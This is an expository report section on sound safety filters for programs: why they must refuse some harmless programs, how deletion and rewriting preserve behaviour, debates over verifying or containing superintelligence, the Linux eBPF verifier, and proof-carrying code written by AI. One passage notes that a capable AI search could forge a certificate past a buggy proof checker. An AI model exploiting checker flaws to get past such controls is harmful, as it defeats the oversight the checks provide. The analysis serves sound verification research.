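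Valmari could not establish whether C++ satisfies a density condition like the one that Köhler and colleagues use, but did prove a result about C++ programs paired with their input files. The result excludes programs with comments, because most long C++ programs contain comments and they do not affect what a program does. At every large size, any tester that is never wrong leaves at least some fixed share of these pairs unresolved. This holds both for pairs that halt and for pairs that run forever. If halting counts as harm, the unresolved pairs that run forever are false refusals.

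### When every error must be a refusal

Bienvenu and colleagues prove a stronger result for checkers whose only permitted failure is to abstain, in what they call effectively optimal languages. An automatic translator can convert any program from any other language into such a language, adding at most a fixed number of bits. Their proof follows Lynch and carries over directly from halting to harm.

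Here, a string of bits counts as compressible if some program less than half its length prints it. Compressible strings are rare because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in 10^15 strings of 100 bits is compressible. For each string s, let p(s) be a program that stores s, runs in parallel all programs less than half as long as s, and does harm if one of them prints s. Then p(s) is harmless exactly when s is not compressible, which is true of nearly every string.

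A sound filter can nevertheless admit only finitely many of these programs. Suppose it admitted infinitely many. Someone could then write a program that runs the filter on p(s) for one string s after another, until the filter admits p(s) for a string at least a thousand times longer than the filter's own text, and then prints that string. This program would be little longer than the filter, so the string would be compressible. But then p(s) would be harmful, and a sound filter would not have admitted it.

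In an effectively optimal language, p(s) is longer than s by only a fixed number of bits, c. These programs therefore make up about 2^(−c) of all programs of their length, however long they are. Every sound filter refuses all of them at large sizes, and nearly all of these refusals are false.

A checker that may sometimes be wrong can handle the same programs easily by admitting every p(s). At 100 bits, it will be wrong on average less than once in 10^15 cases. However, anyone who wants to do harm can choose a long string of zeros for s. A sound checker removes this opportunity, but it has to refuse almost the whole family.

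The share of programs on which a checker must abstain again depends on the programming language. Bienvenu and colleagues describe an artificial language in which, among programs of each length, those that halt come first in alphabetical order. Suppose we know that between 40 and 41 per cent of the programs of some length halt. A checker can then correctly answer "halts" for the first 40 per cent and "runs forever" for the last 59 per cent, and abstain only on the 1 per cent between them. They refine this method to make the share of abstentions as small as desired at infinitely many lengths.

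| Programs | Failures if the checker may be wrong | Failures if it may only abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machines with a one-way tape | Vanishing share as size grows | Vanishing share as size grows |
| Effectively optimal language | As rare as desired at some sizes, but not at all large sizes | At least a fixed share at all large sizes |
| Optimal language in which halting programs come first | As rare as desired at some sizes, but not at all large sizes | As rare as desired at some sizes, but not at all large sizes |

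The fixed share in the second row may be extremely small. If p(s) needs 1,000 bits beyond s, the argument guarantees false refusals for only about one program in 10^301. A real filter may refuse far more than this minimum because it stops early or lacks a useful axiom. These results also weight all texts of the same length equally, whereas people write programs for a purpose and usually know something about why they work. The share of all possible texts that a filter must refuse is therefore a poor guide to the share of submitted programs it will refuse.

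## Whether useful work can be done by programs that pass

A false refusal matters little if another program that does the same work passes. For example, the payroll program that runs q in the background can pass once someone removes q. So a filter can refuse infinitely many harmless programs and still pass others that do all the same work.

Two programs are twins if they perform the same visible actions in the same order on every input. A filter blocks a behaviour only if it refuses a program and all its twins. Because the specification is undecidable, a sound filter must refuse some programs that meet it. Whether the filter also blocks any of those programs' behaviours depends on the specification.

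### Deleting the harmful operation

Suppose that harm consists of a single explicit operation, such as HarmHumans() in the 2021 proof. For any program p, let p* be the same text with every call to HarmHumans() replaced by an idle loop, which runs forever and does nothing. For HaltHarm, this gives:

```
HaltHarm*(T, I)
    run T on I
    loop forever
```

p* is always harmless because it contains no harmful call. If p is harmless on some input, it never reaches a harmful call on that input, so p* does exactly what p does. Every program that is harmless on all inputs therefore has a twin that passes a very simple check, which searches the text for HarmHumans() and admits the program if the call is absent. The check is sound and always stops. It wrongly refuses HaltHarm when T steps right and left forever, but the submitter can send HaltHarm* instead and lose nothing.

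The check assumes that a program can perform the harmful operation only through a call in its own text. A program that could write new instructions into memory and run them might pass the check and still do harm. One remedy is to run all newly written code in an interpreter that doesn't provide the harmful operation. Pérez-Acle assumes a programming environment of roughly this kind, where one program can simulate another without letting it affect the outside world.

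Deleting the harmful instruction works even for a command interpreter connected to a dangerous device, although no total decider can identify which of the interpreter's inputs lead to harm. The edited interpreter carries out every instruction except the harmful one, so a filter can admit it on all inputs at once. On an input that would have led to harm, it does everything the original does up to the harmful act and then idles.

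This is consistent with the undecidability of harm. Anyone can produce p* from p, but p* differs from p exactly when p is harmful, so no procedure can always tell whether the deletion has changed anything. That question no longer matters for safety, only to a user who wants to know in advance whether p* will stop before finishing its work.

A commenter in an online discussion of the 2016 preprint described a physical version of this argument, in which the only way to harm people is to press a certain red button. No general procedure can determine whether a computer that can press the button will do so, but engineers might still build a useful machine that has no access to it. The commenter added that completely isolating a machine from the button may be impossible in practice.

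### Rewriting programs instead of judging them

Hamlen and colleagues study a more general method, in which a rewriter R changes each program M before it runs. R must always stop, and it enforces a policy if it meets two conditions: the rewritten program R(M) must obey the policy for every M, and R(M) must be equivalent to M if M already obeyed the policy. Deleting HarmHumans() meets both conditions.

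Rewriting can enforce some policies that neither an advance check nor an execution monitor can. In one of their examples, a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. To judge this, a monitor would have to compare two whole runs, which may be equivalent overall without matching step by step. A rewriter only has to change the directory-listing operation so that it leaves out the secret file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

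The same trick works for Pérez-Acle's rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret bit, although neither the compliant programs nor the violators are confirmable. A rewriter can make any program ignore the secret bit and run as if the bit were 0. The output then can't depend on the secret, and if the original program complied, its output does not change. A filter that admits only programs rewritten this way therefore loses no compliant behaviour, so the difficulty of recognising compliant programs is a poor guide to how much compliant behaviour a filter must exclude.

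Hamlen and colleagues also prove that rewriting is no more powerful than an advance check if a procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The argument covers policies that forbid certain runs and treat equivalent runs alike. A program M obeys such a policy exactly when it is equivalent to its rewritten version, R(M), so one could check M by computing R(M) and testing whether the two are equivalent. Rewriting can enforce an undecidable policy of this kind only because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether rewriting has changed the program's behavior.

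### When helping and harming are the same act

Deleting a harmful operation preserves a program's useful work only if that work doesn't depend on the operation. An email program, for example, sends helpful and fraudulent messages with the same operation, so deleting it stops both. If some procedure can always determine whether a message is harmful before it is sent, a rewriter can insert that procedure and block only the harmful messages. Otherwise, a filter may have to block some harmless behaviour too.

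Suppose engineers ask a program whether a controller will ever open a certain valve. The answer "it never will" is helpful if true, but if it is false, someone who relies on it may die. For each controller C, printing this answer about C and then stopping is harmless exactly when C never opens the valve.

Suppose that a sound filter admitted at least one program for each of these harmless behaviours. Someone could run all the admitted programs in parallel and collect the assurances they print. Every assurance would be true, because the filter is sound, and every true assurance would eventually appear. This procedure would list exactly the controllers that never open the valve, which no procedure can do. So for some true assurances, a sound filter must refuse every program that prints them.

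This loss is less serious than it may seem. If a program prints a true assurance without any grounds for it, the assurance is true only by luck, and engineers would be unwise to act on it. If they insist on a proof they can check, the filter can use the same proof. The filter loses only the true assurances that its proof system cannot support.

Hamlen and colleagues give an example in which a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. The program can declare that it has finished, and the service then lends the resource to someone else. The declaration is useful unless the program uses the resource again, in which case it is dangerous. A monitor that waits for that to happen will detect the problem too late, when two programs may already be using the resource. To judge the declaration when the program makes it, the monitor would have to predict the rest of the run. A designer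 could avoid the problem by making the declaration cut off the program's access, but the system in this example cannot do that.

### Programs that must always answer

A filter also loses behaviours when the specification requires an answer to every request but sets no deadline. The fact that always-answering programs are not confirmable is not enough to prove this, because harmless programs are not confirmable either when harm is a single operation, and in that case a filter need not lose any behaviours.

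Suppose requests and answers are whole numbers, and a filter admits only programs that answer every request. We can list the admitted programs as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on by running the filter on all texts in parallel. Define a function d whose answer to request n is one more than pₙ's answer to the same request. If the list began with the three programs below, d would start with 6, 2 and 5.

| Program | Request 0 | Request 1 | Request 2 |
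|---|---|---|---|
| p₀, which always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| p₁, which repeats the request | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| p₂, which squares the request | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| d | 6 | 2 | 5 |

A program can compute d by finding pₙ in the list, running it on request n and adding 1. This always produces an answer because pₙ does. But d differs from each admitted program pₙ on request n, so the filter rejects every program that computes d.

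A rewriter cannot enforce the duty to answer. If one could, applying it to every program text would produce a list of programs that always answer and that together compute every always-answering function. But d shows that no such list exists. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, if equivalent programs must halt on the same inputs, rewriting cannot enforce even the much weaker duty to halt on at least one input.

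The table also shows that the admitted programs do not include an interpreter for their own language. If they did, a programmer could easily use it to write d. A language in which every program halts therefore cannot express its own interpreter, provided that it can do simple things like adding 1.

Programmers nevertheless use such languages. In the online discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, a commenter gives the example of Coq, a system for writing formal proofs whose type system accepts only programs that halt. A simpler example, which this report calls the loop language, has ordinary arithmetic and loops, but the number of repetitions must be fixed before each loop starts.

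The functions that the loop language cannot compute take extraordinarily long to compute in any language. If an ordinary program always finishes within some number of steps, and the loop language can calculate that number from the input, a loop program can simulate the ordinary one for that many steps and return its answer. The loop language can calculate 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, and much larger numbers, which are enough steps for any calculation that people could wait for. The best-known function it cannot compute is the Ackermann function, which takes two numbers and grows so fast that its value at 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits.

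### How much longer the admitted programs may be

Even if a restricted language can compute a function, the program may be far too long to write. Manuel Blum proved a general result about this in *On the Size of Machines* (1967), and the loop language is an example.

Suppose someone lists all programs in the loop language in order of length. An ordinary program receives a number m and looks up the mth program in the list. It returns 0 if that program has more than 10^100 characters. Otherwise, it runs the mth program on m and returns the result plus 1. This ordinary program can be quite short, because it needs only an interpreter for the loop language and a few more lines.

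The same argument as for d shows that its answers differ somewhere from those of every loop program with up to 10^100 characters. But it gives a non-zero answer to only finitely many requests, so a loop program can compute the same function by storing those answers in a table. The shortest such program therefore has more than 10^100 characters, whereas the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

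The number 10^100 is arbitrary. Blum's theorem implies that for any computable function f, some function has an ordinary program of length n but no restricted program of length f(n) or less. This holds for always-halting languages in general, so a better language design cannot remove the gap. *Subrecursive programming languages, part I* (Constable and Borodin, 1972) cites Blum's paper in its study of efficiency and program structure in restricted languages.

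The gap appears only if the restricted program must give the same answers on every input. For any ordinary program, one can write a loop program that simulates it for up to 2^100 steps and returns "no answer" if it has not finished. The loop program always halts and is longer than the original by only a fixed amount. It gives the same answer whenever the original finishes within the limit, which would take about 40 trillion years to reach at a billion steps a second. In practice, requiring programs to halt rules out very little useful work, but it does not make them harmless, since a program can do harm before it halts.

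### Whether superintelligence needs unrestricted programs

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that it "cannot be useful" for containing superintelligence. They say superintelligent machines are programmed in Turing-complete languages, which can express a universal machine, and have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as their input. Alfonseca and colleagues think this is unavoidable if machines are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

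Their own model does not support this conclusion. If HarmHumans() is the only harmful operation, deleting it from a superintelligent program R leaves a program that can still simulate a universal machine, as their Assumption 2 requires, and can do everything R does except harm. Assumption 2 also allows other harmful operations, which deleting HarmHumans() would not remove. In that case, how much useful work R loses when it is restricted depends on how closely the harmful acts resemble the useful ones. Computability theory cannot determine this, because it depends on what people want the machine to do.

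The features they list are also weaker obstacles than they suggest. Turing completeness is a property of a language, and many programs in a Turing-complete language are easy to verify. Powerful sensors and complicated input do not by themselves prevent a proof either. If the last step of an insulin pump's program limits the dose to 10 units an hour, the limit holds whatever the sensors report. A rich environment mainly makes it harder to write the specification and the world model.

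Recent results in mathematics show that very difficult work can pass a strict check. As Kang and Kim describe, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly four thousand mathematical problems and in October 2026 published more than 700 of the resulting manuscripts, many with formal proofs in Lean. Lean's checker can verify each of these proofs without anyone predicting what the model would do. It rejects a faulty proof even if the theorem is true, so it is incomplete in the same way as a conservative filter. The example supports only part of the case for filters, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether publishing it is harmless. There is also no comparably precise test of whether a plan to end an epidemic would succeed.

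### The reply from Cambridge

CSER denies that a superintelligence would need to run arbitrary programs. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and a capable system would presumably choose routines that are likely to finish and help with the problem. CSER also points out that engineers have proved an operating system correct and can write code to be easier to verify.

This reply shows that the 2021 theorem does not rule out a proof about a well-designed program, but not that anyone could design a superintelligence for which such a proof is possible. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

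CSER's claim that AI need not run arbitrary subroutines is also doubtful as a description of useful software. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page contains, and AI agents routinely write and run new code. But a system can safely run any code in an isolated interpreter if everything the system might do afterwards is harmless whatever the code returns. For example, the pump could use any program to forecast a patient's needs, because the limit on the dose does not depend on the forecast. If the safe dose varies from hour to hour and the pump relies on the forecast to stay below it, the proof has to cover the forecasting program too.

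One of the reply's co-authors put the objection more strongly in the forum discussion of Rice's theorem, where he or she wrote that this type of reasoning "proves too much" because it implies that nobody can show any property of any program. The objection is fair only against inferring from the theorem that a particular AI system cannot be verified. It is not fair against the theorem itself, since Alfonseca and colleagues state that the undecidability of halting does not mean that no program can be predicted to halt.

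### Systems built from proven parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building systems whose outputs are guaranteed from the start to be acceptable, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. They assume a judge function J(i, o) that always determines whether the output o is acceptable for the input i. They then add a final step to any model that always halts. This step returns the model's output if J accepts it and otherwise returns a dummy output that J accepts, so every output of the combined system is acceptable.

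This is another form of deletion, with J replacing the text search. If J approves all of a model's outputs, the final step changes nothing, so no acceptable behaviour is lost among models that halt. Melo and colleagues note that running J takes extra time and that the dummy outputs may make the system less accurate.

They also acknowledge that defining J is the main difficulty. If the output is an insulin dose, J can compare it with a limit. If the output is a program that someone will run, J would have to be a total decider for harm, which cannot exist. J could be a conservative filter instead, but the system would then withhold some harmless programs.

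Melo and colleagues also suggest starting with a finite set of models and operations that have a proven property, and combining them into an infinite family of systems that all have it. This works well for halting. An ordinary neural network always halts because it has a finite number of layers, each of which takes a fixed amount of computation. Harmlessness is harder, because programs that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. For example, two pump programs that each deliver at most 6 units an hour both stay within a limit of 10, but together they may deliver 12. The method requires operations that preserve harmlessness, and Melo and colleagues do not show that a superintelligence could be built from them.

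Loops cause a similar problem. A language model that generates text until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit, and approving each output separately does not show that the whole sequence is acceptable. Melo and colleagues propose a global step counter that forces the agent into one of a small number of final states. They suggest about 32 (2^5) final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

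The claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable holds only if input length is limited. If every input has L bits, a checker can run the system on all 2^L inputs, although this is usually far too slow. If inputs can be of any length, a counterexample is a program that receives a number n, runs a fixed program T on a fixed input I for n steps, and does harm if T has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is harmless on all of them exactly when T never halts on I, so a general test for harmlessness would solve the halting problem.

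### Whether general intelligence rules out certification

Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem, because no procedure can confirm every guarantee that holds across all finite configurations of hardware. No such procedure exists, but Melo and colleagues do not need one. A single proof can cover infinitely many configurations if the system is suitably designed. For example, a final step that limits a dose to 10 units does so on a computer of any size.

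Gumbau Mezquita also makes a broader claim, the "Expressivity Invariant", that any system expressive enough to be capable of general intelligence is too expressive for an algorithm to certify as safe. The claim is supported partly by a trilemma, which states that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

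The proof treats one fixed environment and all finite environments separately. In a fixed environment, checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If PSPACE contains problems with no tractable solution, as most researchers believe, then no tractable verifier can be right about all these specifications. Across all finite environments, the question is undecidable, so no verifier, however slow, can be right about every case. Gumbau Mezquita adds that some specifications in a fixed environment have no sub-exponential checking procedure, but this does not follow from the assumption, which rules out only tractable procedures.

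The trilemma does not rule out a conservative filter, because such a filter is not complete. The trilemma is also about which programs are refused, not which behaviours are lost. If a call to HarmHumans() is the only source of harm, searching a program's text for that call is sound and very fast. The search refuses some harmless programs, but any harmless behaviour can still be produced by a program that passes.

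The Expressivity Invariant does not hold for computing power alone. A universal interpreter with HarmHumans() deleted can still carry out every computation, and it is easy to prove that it never performs the harmful operation. Gumbau Mezquita defines safety by the function a program computes, but a similar example works under that definition. If a safe program must never output an odd number, an interpreter can run any program it receives and double the result. Its output is always even, and a reader can recover the original result by halving it. Doubling would not prevent harm that comes from what the reader learns, because the reader would still learn it.

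Gumbau Mezquita's definition of general intelligence also requires open-ended self-modification. That adds a separate difficulty, because a proof about a program does not automatically cover the program that replaces it.

Gumbau Mezquita describes each method of containing practical AI systems as a sacrifice. For example, a system that must attach a proof of safety to each action cannot carry out safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. But it may be able to achieve the same result with a program that is easier to verify, perhaps by adding a limit as the final step. If the action is safe only when a long calculation is correct, a limit is not enough, and the system must prove the calculation correct or give up the action.

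## How much working filters refuse

Every sound filter refuses infinitely many harmless programs, but that theorem doesn't show how often a real filter refuses a program somebody wants to run. Measured refusal rates vary enormously with the programs, the rule and the effort put into finding proofs.

### Tiny programs and random ones

Pérez-Acle took measurements in a toy language whose instructions load and copy numbers, count up and down, jump, publish a value, perform the forbidden act or return an answer. One experiment covered all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions that use two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Sound methods, which give a verdict only when there is finite evidence for it, settled whether the program breaks the rule against the forbidden act in 98.2 per cent of cases and were never wrong. A filter built on the same methods would therefore wrongly refuse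 at most 1.8 per cent of these programs, or about 8,700. It would admit less than 98.2 per cent, because some of the verdicts were "harmful".

How much a filter refuses depends as much on the rule it enforces as on the programs it checks. The sound methods settled only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose correct classification was known when the rule was that published output must not depend on a secret bit.

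Among the 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, at least half of the harmful ones at every length act within six steps, and at 24 instructions 99 per cent act by about step 21. A short test therefore catches nearly all harmful programs. Under the secrecy rule, however, tests of 64 steps or more wrongly failed between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and running the test for 4,096 steps did not help. The programs that still failed publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret is, but at a speed that depends on the secret. If one run publishes a zero every three steps and the other every five, the two records differ in length almost whenever the test stops. A proof that both runs publish zeros forever would clear such a program.

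Pérez-Acle also examined every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four and five states. There are 2,744 with three states and 5,153,632 with five, and an exact decision is possible for all of them. The simplest sound check refuses any machine that contains the forbidden operation anywhere. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the harmless three-state machines but only 47.3 per cent of the harmless five-state ones. The harmless machines it refuses have the forbidden operation in an unreachable state, and larger machines have more room for such states. Deleting that operation produces a machine that behaves identically and passes the check, so these refusals rule out no behaviour. The corresponding check for secrecy refuses any machine that publishes anything, and the share it admitted fell from 35.3 per cent with three states to 10.9 per cent with five. Those refusals do rule out behaviour,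 because a machine that may not publish cannot do the work of one that does.

None of these rates applies when a program's author knows how the checker works. Such an author can get a harmful program past any fixed test by delaying the forbidden act until the test is over. The author can also write a harmless program that a given sound filter will always refuse, but this only blocks the author's own program. The refusal rate that matters for a sound filter is therefore the one for programs submitted in good faith. Random sequences of instructions are a poor sample of those programs too. Working programs are far longer and loop on purpose, which makes them harder to analyse, but their authors usually have some reason to think they are safe.

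### What a filter would refuse among five-state machines

Alfonseca and colleagues cited the five-state Turing machines as unresolved, but a proof by Blanchard and colleagues later settled them. Blanchard and colleagues also count the machines that each method handled, so we can work out how many machines a filter with those methods would have refused.

Suppose someone submits HaltHarm on each of the 181,385,789 machines, starting from a blank tape. HaltHarm does harm on the 48,379,894 machines that halt, so a sound filter always refuses it there. The other 133,005,895 machines never halt, so any refusal of HaltHarm on them is false. The table slightly simplifies the order in which the formal proof applies its methods.

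| Method added to the filter | Harmless cases it admits | False refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting loops | 126,994,099 | 6,011,796 |
| Closed sets described by short strings on the tape | 6,005,142 | 6,654 |
| Closed sets described by repeated strings | 6,577 | 77 |
| Stored certificates | 40 | 37 |
| Individual proofs, and matches with machines already settled | 37 | 0 |

Loop detection here also finds machines that repeat an earlier configuration further along the tape. On its own it would leave a false-refusal rate of 4.5 per cent, and the second method cuts this to 0.005 per cent. For each of the 40 machines in the fourth row, the formal proof contains a description of a closed set that somebody had found beforehand, and only checks that the description works.

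In 2003 a program by Georgi Georgiev left 43 machines unsettled. Thirteen machines later needed individual proofs, and all of them were either among those 43 or among the machines Georgiev said he had settled by hand. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. An online collaboration later proved it in about two years, with roughly 38,000 lines of formal proof.

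Unlike a random sample, this population includes every machine that an adversary could write with five states. Proofs now cover all of them, but they do not cover every machine with six states. When Blanchard and colleagues published their paper in 2025, about 2,000 individual proofs had still left some 1,214 of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines to consider unsettled, or about one in 27 million.

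One of the 1,214, nicknamed Antihydra, computes a sequence of whole numbers that starts with 8. Each later number is one and a half times the one before, rounded down if the result is not whole, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the sequence behaves roughly like a series of coin flips, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000.

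A conservative filter must still refuse HaltHarm on Antihydra, because a tiny estimated chance of halting does not prove that the program never halts. Most people would run it anyway, but the filter's strictness has some justification. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when a proof shows that it never does. They also predict that nobody will ever prove the six-state value, though they know that earlier predictions of this sort were wrong.

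### The Linux kernel's verifier

Linux has a conservative filter in daily use. Users can extend its kernel, the core of the operating system, with small programs in a format called eBPF, for example to direct network traffic or trace faults. A faulty program in the kernel can crash the computer or let an attacker take it over, so a part of the kernel called the verifier checks each program when someone loads it. The verifier admits a program only if it can establish that the program uses memory safely and always finishes. It doesn't check whether the program is useful or benevolent, so an admitted program could still send network traffic to the wrong place.

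According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier's rules exclude programs that contain unreachable instructions or unbounded loops, and programs too large for it to analyse. The size limit is a million instructions, or 4,096 for unprivileged users. The verifier then steps through each remaining program, tracking what each value could be.

This tracking is approximate, which leads to more refusals. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. The verifier tracks the second record's start and length as separate numbers, each between 0 and 800, but does not track the connection between them. It therefore calculates that the record might end at byte 1,600,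 and refuses the program.

More precise methods could track the connection, but they would slow the kernel and add complicated code to the part of the system that must be free of errors. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) likewise reports that an overly conservative verifier rejects many valid programs, but that the verifier's growing size and frequent changes make it harder to keep correct.

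Whether the verifier accepts a program can also depend on the compiler. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program that just adds 1 to a number. When it is compiled without optimisation, the verifier refuses it with a message about invalid memory access. Such a message identifies the instruction where checking stopped, but the program may have lost the necessary information much earlier, and the developer has to work out where.

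*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes to popular eBPF projects in which developers had reworked a program to satisfy the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. Most often, in 27 cases, developers broke up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 others, they rewrote the source so that the compiler would produce code the verifier could analyze. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs inside the kernel, had to split their code into seven programs that call one another.

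These 72 refusals took up developers' time but did not prevent the work, which fits the idea that a refused program often has an equivalent that passes. However, the sample is biased towards that conclusion because developers who give up leave no change to count.

The eBPF verifier refuses some safe programs because it has to be fast and simple enough to run inside the kernel. Undecidability has little to do with these refusals. An eBPF program that finishes within a fixed number of steps has only finitely many possible runs, so a checker could in principle try them all.

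### Programs that bring their own proofs

Proof-carrying code can reduce these refusals by requiring whoever supplies a program to also supply a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules. The receiver works out from the program's text what needs proving and checks that the proof establishes exactly that before running the program. If someone alters the program on the way, what needs proving will generally change and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program still obeys the rules.

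*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025), a proposal to kernel developers, would add a limited form of this to Linux. The existing verifier would still do its usual analysis and require a proof only where it would otherwise refuse the program. On the program with two records, it would stop at the second write and output the two conditions that must hold for the write to go wrong: u is between 0 and 800, and u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. A solver outside the kernel would then look for a proof that no value of u satisfies both. The kernel would check the proof and continue its analysis.

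The proof that Cai and colleagues set out for this program has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Most of the steps handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The important step cancels u against −u, which shows that the write ends at byte 800.

Even an obvious fact can need a long proof in this format. In Sun's example, a value can only be 0 or −134, but the verifier follows a branch that the program takes only if the value is −136. It finds an error on that impossible branch and refuses the program. The proof that the branch is impossible has 715 steps. Checking is still fast because the kernel reads through the proof once. The largest proofs in Sun's tests, at about 8 megabytes, took less than 3 seconds to check.

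With these proofs, the kernel could admit 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused, or 79 per cent. Because the collection was chosen for its refusals, this figure measures how many known refusals a proof can reverse, not how often developers ordinarily have an eBPF program refused. Sun explained that the 512 were left from 1,588 files after those that led the verifier through the same analysis were removed. Many come from the same source code, and another message in the discussion notes that the project found false refusals by compiling one source with different settings.

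The proofs shift some of the trust to the program that checks them. Sun's checker has about 5,000 lines, compared with more than 500,000 for a solver. Two rules of inference would be enough in principle, but the checker has 50 because the extra rules shorten proofs. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps the checker accepted the supplier's conclusion without checking it. They showed that an attacker could forge a certificate and get an unsafe program into the kernel.

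Keel, the replacement for the faulty checker, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. It still relies on the C compiler and on the verifier to state correctly what needs proving. In tests on real eBPF programs, Keel admitted exactly the same files as the old checker. On 1,891 separate certificates, it accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones the old checker had rejected, and it rejected the forgeries. It was also 1.3 times as fast. In these tests, the sound filter made no more false refusals than the unsound one.

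Other projects require more from the supplier. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) lets programmers annotate their code with the facts that a proof will need. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificate includes a claim about each loop, such as how a counter relates to the end of a network packet. The kernel checks that the claim is true when the loop starts, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies every memory access is safe. The kernel no longer has to discover the claim by exploring the loop repeatedly. The prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and its developers consider the shared definition of safety a central design problem.

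### When AI writes the proofs

Ordinary solvers can find the small arithmetic proofs that these eBPF programs need. Proofs about longer programs usually need intermediate claims, such as what remains true each time a loop repeats. Supplying these claims used to take a lot of skilled human work, but AI models can now do much of it.

DafnyBench tests this ability with 782 programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. Each program is missing some of the hints that the verifier needs, and a model has to restore them. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the best model succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs when the test came out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later evaluation in which the best single model succeeded on about 89 per cent, and about 96 per cent were solved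 by at least one model. If we treat the verifier as a filter, its false refusals on these programs fell from 32 to about 4 per cent while its rules stayed the same.

Writing both a program and its proof from a specification alone is harder. Vericoding, the largest benchmark of this kind, has more than 12,000 tasks, and the pass rate on its Lean tasks was 27 per cent when it was released.

A program that passes the filter may still be worse than the one people wanted. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that writes verified solutions to programming problems. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, the verifier accepted 52 of its programs. The researchers then converted these to Python and ran them on the original tests, which limit time and memory. Six passed, 44 ran out of time, and 2 ran out of memory. The conversion to Python may explain some of the slowness, but the need for a proof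 also favors simple, slow methods over clever ones. Twins that perform the same visible actions can differ greatly in speed, so some of the harm from filtering may be slower programs rather than refusals.

Newer models have already overtaken the ones that produced these results, and recent work in mathematics better shows the scale now possible. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected translating it into a form a computer could check to take years. Dozens of AI agents did it in 11 days, with occasional guidance from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

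*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents did it again two months later, in 28.7 hours. This time no researcher directed the work, and the agents organised themselves with a shared database and general-purpose tools. They produced a third as much text as the first project, and the finished proof was a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project.

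Both teams were formalising a proof that people already had. Similarly, a programmer who understands why a program is safe has an argument that nobody has written out in enough detail for a machine to check. Until recently, writing it out took so much work that almost nobody did it for ordinary software. If this keeps getting easier, a filter could reasonably demand a proof with every program, and most refusals of well-understood programs would disappear. But the proof would need a definition of harm, and there is no short one that everyone accepts, as there is for the statement of the theorem about Fermat's equation.

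Searches that take little compute also help attackers. A harmful program has no genuine safety proof, but an AI system that searches exhaustively may find a text that a faulty checker accepts. The 13 bugs in the kernel's proof checker went unnoticed until researchers tried to formalise it. The more capable the submitter, the more a filter needs a checker that has itself been proved correct, such as Keel.

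### Refusals that cheaper proofs do not remove

A filter will keep refusing some programs even if proofs become easy to produce. The simplest case is a program that breaks a rule the operators imposed for convenience. The Linux verifier rejects loops without a fixed limit, so proving that such a loop always ends won't get the program accepted unless the developers change the rule.

The safety of other programs depends on mathematics that nobody knows how to do. HaltHarm on Antihydra is one example, and nobody yet has an argument to formalise. AI may find one, but an operator cannot plan on it. Few useful programs depend on such questions for their safety, and in those that do, a programmer can often add a limit or check that makes the question irrelevant.

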